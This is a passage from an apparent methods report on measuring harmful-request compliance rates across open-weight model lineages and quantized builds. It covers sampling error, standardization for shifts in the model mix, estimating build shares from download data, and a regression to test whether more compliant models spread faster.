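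An average over several lineages can be measured more precisely than a single build. With 560 prompts and 18% churn, the standard error is 1.8 points for one build and about 0.6 points for the average over eight lineages, if their errors are independent. All eight lineages receive the same prompts, so some of their errors will probably coincide, making the true standard error of the average higher than 0.6 points.

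Repeated samples reduce a different kind of error. For a fixed set of prompts:

standard error = √(average variance within a prompt ÷ (number of prompts × samples per prompt))

At temperature 0.7, the original Llama-3.2-3B had an average within-prompt variance of 0.091. Across 562 prompts, this gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points with one sample per prompt and 0.6 with five. These standard errors apply to the rate on those 562 prompts. Estimating how the model would respond to other harmful requests requires more prompts, and extra samples per prompt help much less.

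NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, separates these two goals as benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. It describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On the first task, results varied less within each question and more between questions than on the second. By the same logic, a monitor should add prompts in the first case and samples in the second.

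### Adjusting for the mix of models and builds

Once a monitor has measured each combination of lineage and build, it can calculate how much of a change comes from the mix. The method is *standardization*, which demographers use to compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations:

standardized rate = sum over all combinations of (fixed share × measured compliance)

Suppose there are two lineages, X and Y, with these compliance rates and shares of all copies (the figures are invented):

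| Lineage | Compliance at full precision | Compliance at 4 bits | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 16% | 60% | 40% |
| Y | 20% | 26% | 40% | 60% |

In both lineages, the share of 4-bit copies grows from 20% to 70%. At the start, X's copies comply with 11.2% of harmful requests on average and Y's with 21.2%, so the population average is 15.2%. At the end, X's copies comply with 14.2% and Y's with 24.2%, and the population average is 20.2%, a rise of 5 points although no model has changed.

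Changing one kind of share at a time splits the rise into two parts. With the new lineage shares and the old build shares, the average would be 17.2%, so the change in lineage mix accounts for 2 points. The move to 4-bit copies accounts for the other 3. Updating the build shares first gives the same split, because 4-bit rounding adds 6 points in both lineages.

With the starting shares held fixed, the standardized rate is 15.2% at both dates, as it should be, since no model changed. If a developer update had raised both of Y's rates by 4 points, the standardized rate would have risen to 16.8% and the ordinary average to 22.6%.

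In this example, a simpler correction would also work. A monitor could measure the 4-bit effect once, in X, and subtract 6 points from each 4-bit copy's result. The averages would then be 14% at the start and 16% at the end, which are the true averages at full precision.

The shortcut fails if the effect has the opposite sign in Y. Suppose Y's 4-bit build complies with 14% of requests instead of 26%:

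| Measure | Start | End | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all copies | 14.2% | 15.2% | +0.9 |
| True average at full precision | 14.0% | 16.0% | +2.0 |
| Average after subtracting 6 points per 4-bit copy | 13.0% | 11.0% | −2.1 |

The correction turns a 2-point rise at full precision into a 2-point fall. Correcting by the average of the two effects would not help either, because that average is zero and the monitor would report the uncorrected rise of 0.9 points. The monitor therefore has to measure the effect separately in each lineage, and the statistical model has to keep its interaction term for the same reason.

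The split between lineages and builds also becomes ambiguous. The move to 4 bits lowers average compliance by 0.6 points if the monitor updates the lineage shares first, but raises it by 0.6 points if the monitor updates the build shares first. The sign changes because most copies belong to X in one calculation and to Y in the other. A monitor should report both results or their average, which here attributes the whole 0.9-point rise to the lineage mix.

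### Finding the shares

In practice, the share of each build in use does change. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed weekly Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a fivefold rise in quantization. Among models released in the last year of that period, 16.4% of downloads came from lmstudio-community, an online group that publishes other developers' models.

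Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), a company may download a model once and run it on a large scale, while automated software tests download small models repeatedly. Still, the report found that downloads correlate strongly with other available usage data. Longpre and colleagues reduced the distortion by counting one download per user per day and, in some analyses, only downloads within a year of a model's release.

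A monitor also has to check how a dataset counts builds. *The ATOM Report* leaves GGUF and MLX copies out of its counts of derived models, which is reasonable for counting fine-tunes but removes many of the builds a monitor needs. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit downloads of a quantized copy to its base model. That gives each lineage's share of downloads, but calculating each build's share requires separate counts for each build.

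Errors in the shares carry over into the estimated average. In the example where 4-bit rounding adds 6 points to both lineages, overestimating the 4-bit share by 10 percentage points would raise the average by 0.6 points. Repeating the calculation with shares from a second source, such as a host's traffic data, would show whether the conclusion depends on which shares are used.

### When a change counts as selection

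Before attributing a rise in compliance to selection among models, a monitor should check that the rise persists at a fixed configuration. In the original example, the full-precision average rises from 14% to 16% because Y gains share, so 2 of the 5 percentage points remain when configuration is fixed. The other 3 may reflect selection among builds, in the sense of the Price equation, but they are not evidence that more compliant lineages are spreading.

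The rise also has to exceed both the changes seen in the null comparisons and those expected from chance. If the unchanged copies moved by 1.5 points between rounds, a 2-point rise is weak evidence. Chance also affects which lineages get copied, which Gilestro compares to rare surnames vanishing from small villages. With two lineages, there is a 50% chance that the more compliant one grows faster, even if compliance has no effect on copying. With five lineages that grow at different rates for unrelated reasons, the chance that their growth exactly follows their order of compliance is 1 in 120.

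A change can pass both checks without selection, because fine-tuning that usually lowers refusal would also raise average compliance. To show selection, a monitor has to find that compliance predicts later copying after allowing for cost and size. A regression can test this:

log(later copies ÷ earlier copies) = a + b × compliance + c × file size + d × price + other traits

A value of b clearly above zero would mean that more compliant models gained more copies than less compliant models of similar size and price. The monitor should measure compliance before the period in which it counts new copies. Otherwise, a developer's update to an already popular model could create the correlation.

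Many traits affect a model's popularity. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face. Popular models had longer descriptions, more code examples and more links to papers and code. Size, number of files and quantization also helped predict popularity. A monitor should control for these traits and for ability, since a model that refuses less may also be better at ordinary tasks.

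A study of selection should also decide in advance what counts as copying. In Wu and colleagues' data, downloads and likes had a correlation of only 0.36, and quantized models showed contrasting patterns on the two measures. Their sample would suit such a study poorly because they excluded models with fewer than two likes. This removed 93% of the models that had passed the earlier filters, including most of the copies that failed to spread.

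The eight-lineage panel is too small for this regression. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between compliance and later growth, a monitor would need about 200 independent lineages. Testing each in a single reference configuration with 560 prompts would produce about 112,000 replies, roughly a third of the number that Prasad and Pal judged. If b were close to zero while compliance at a fixed configuration kept rising, the more likely cause would be fine-tuning that lowers refusal in most descendants, regardless of which ones people copy.
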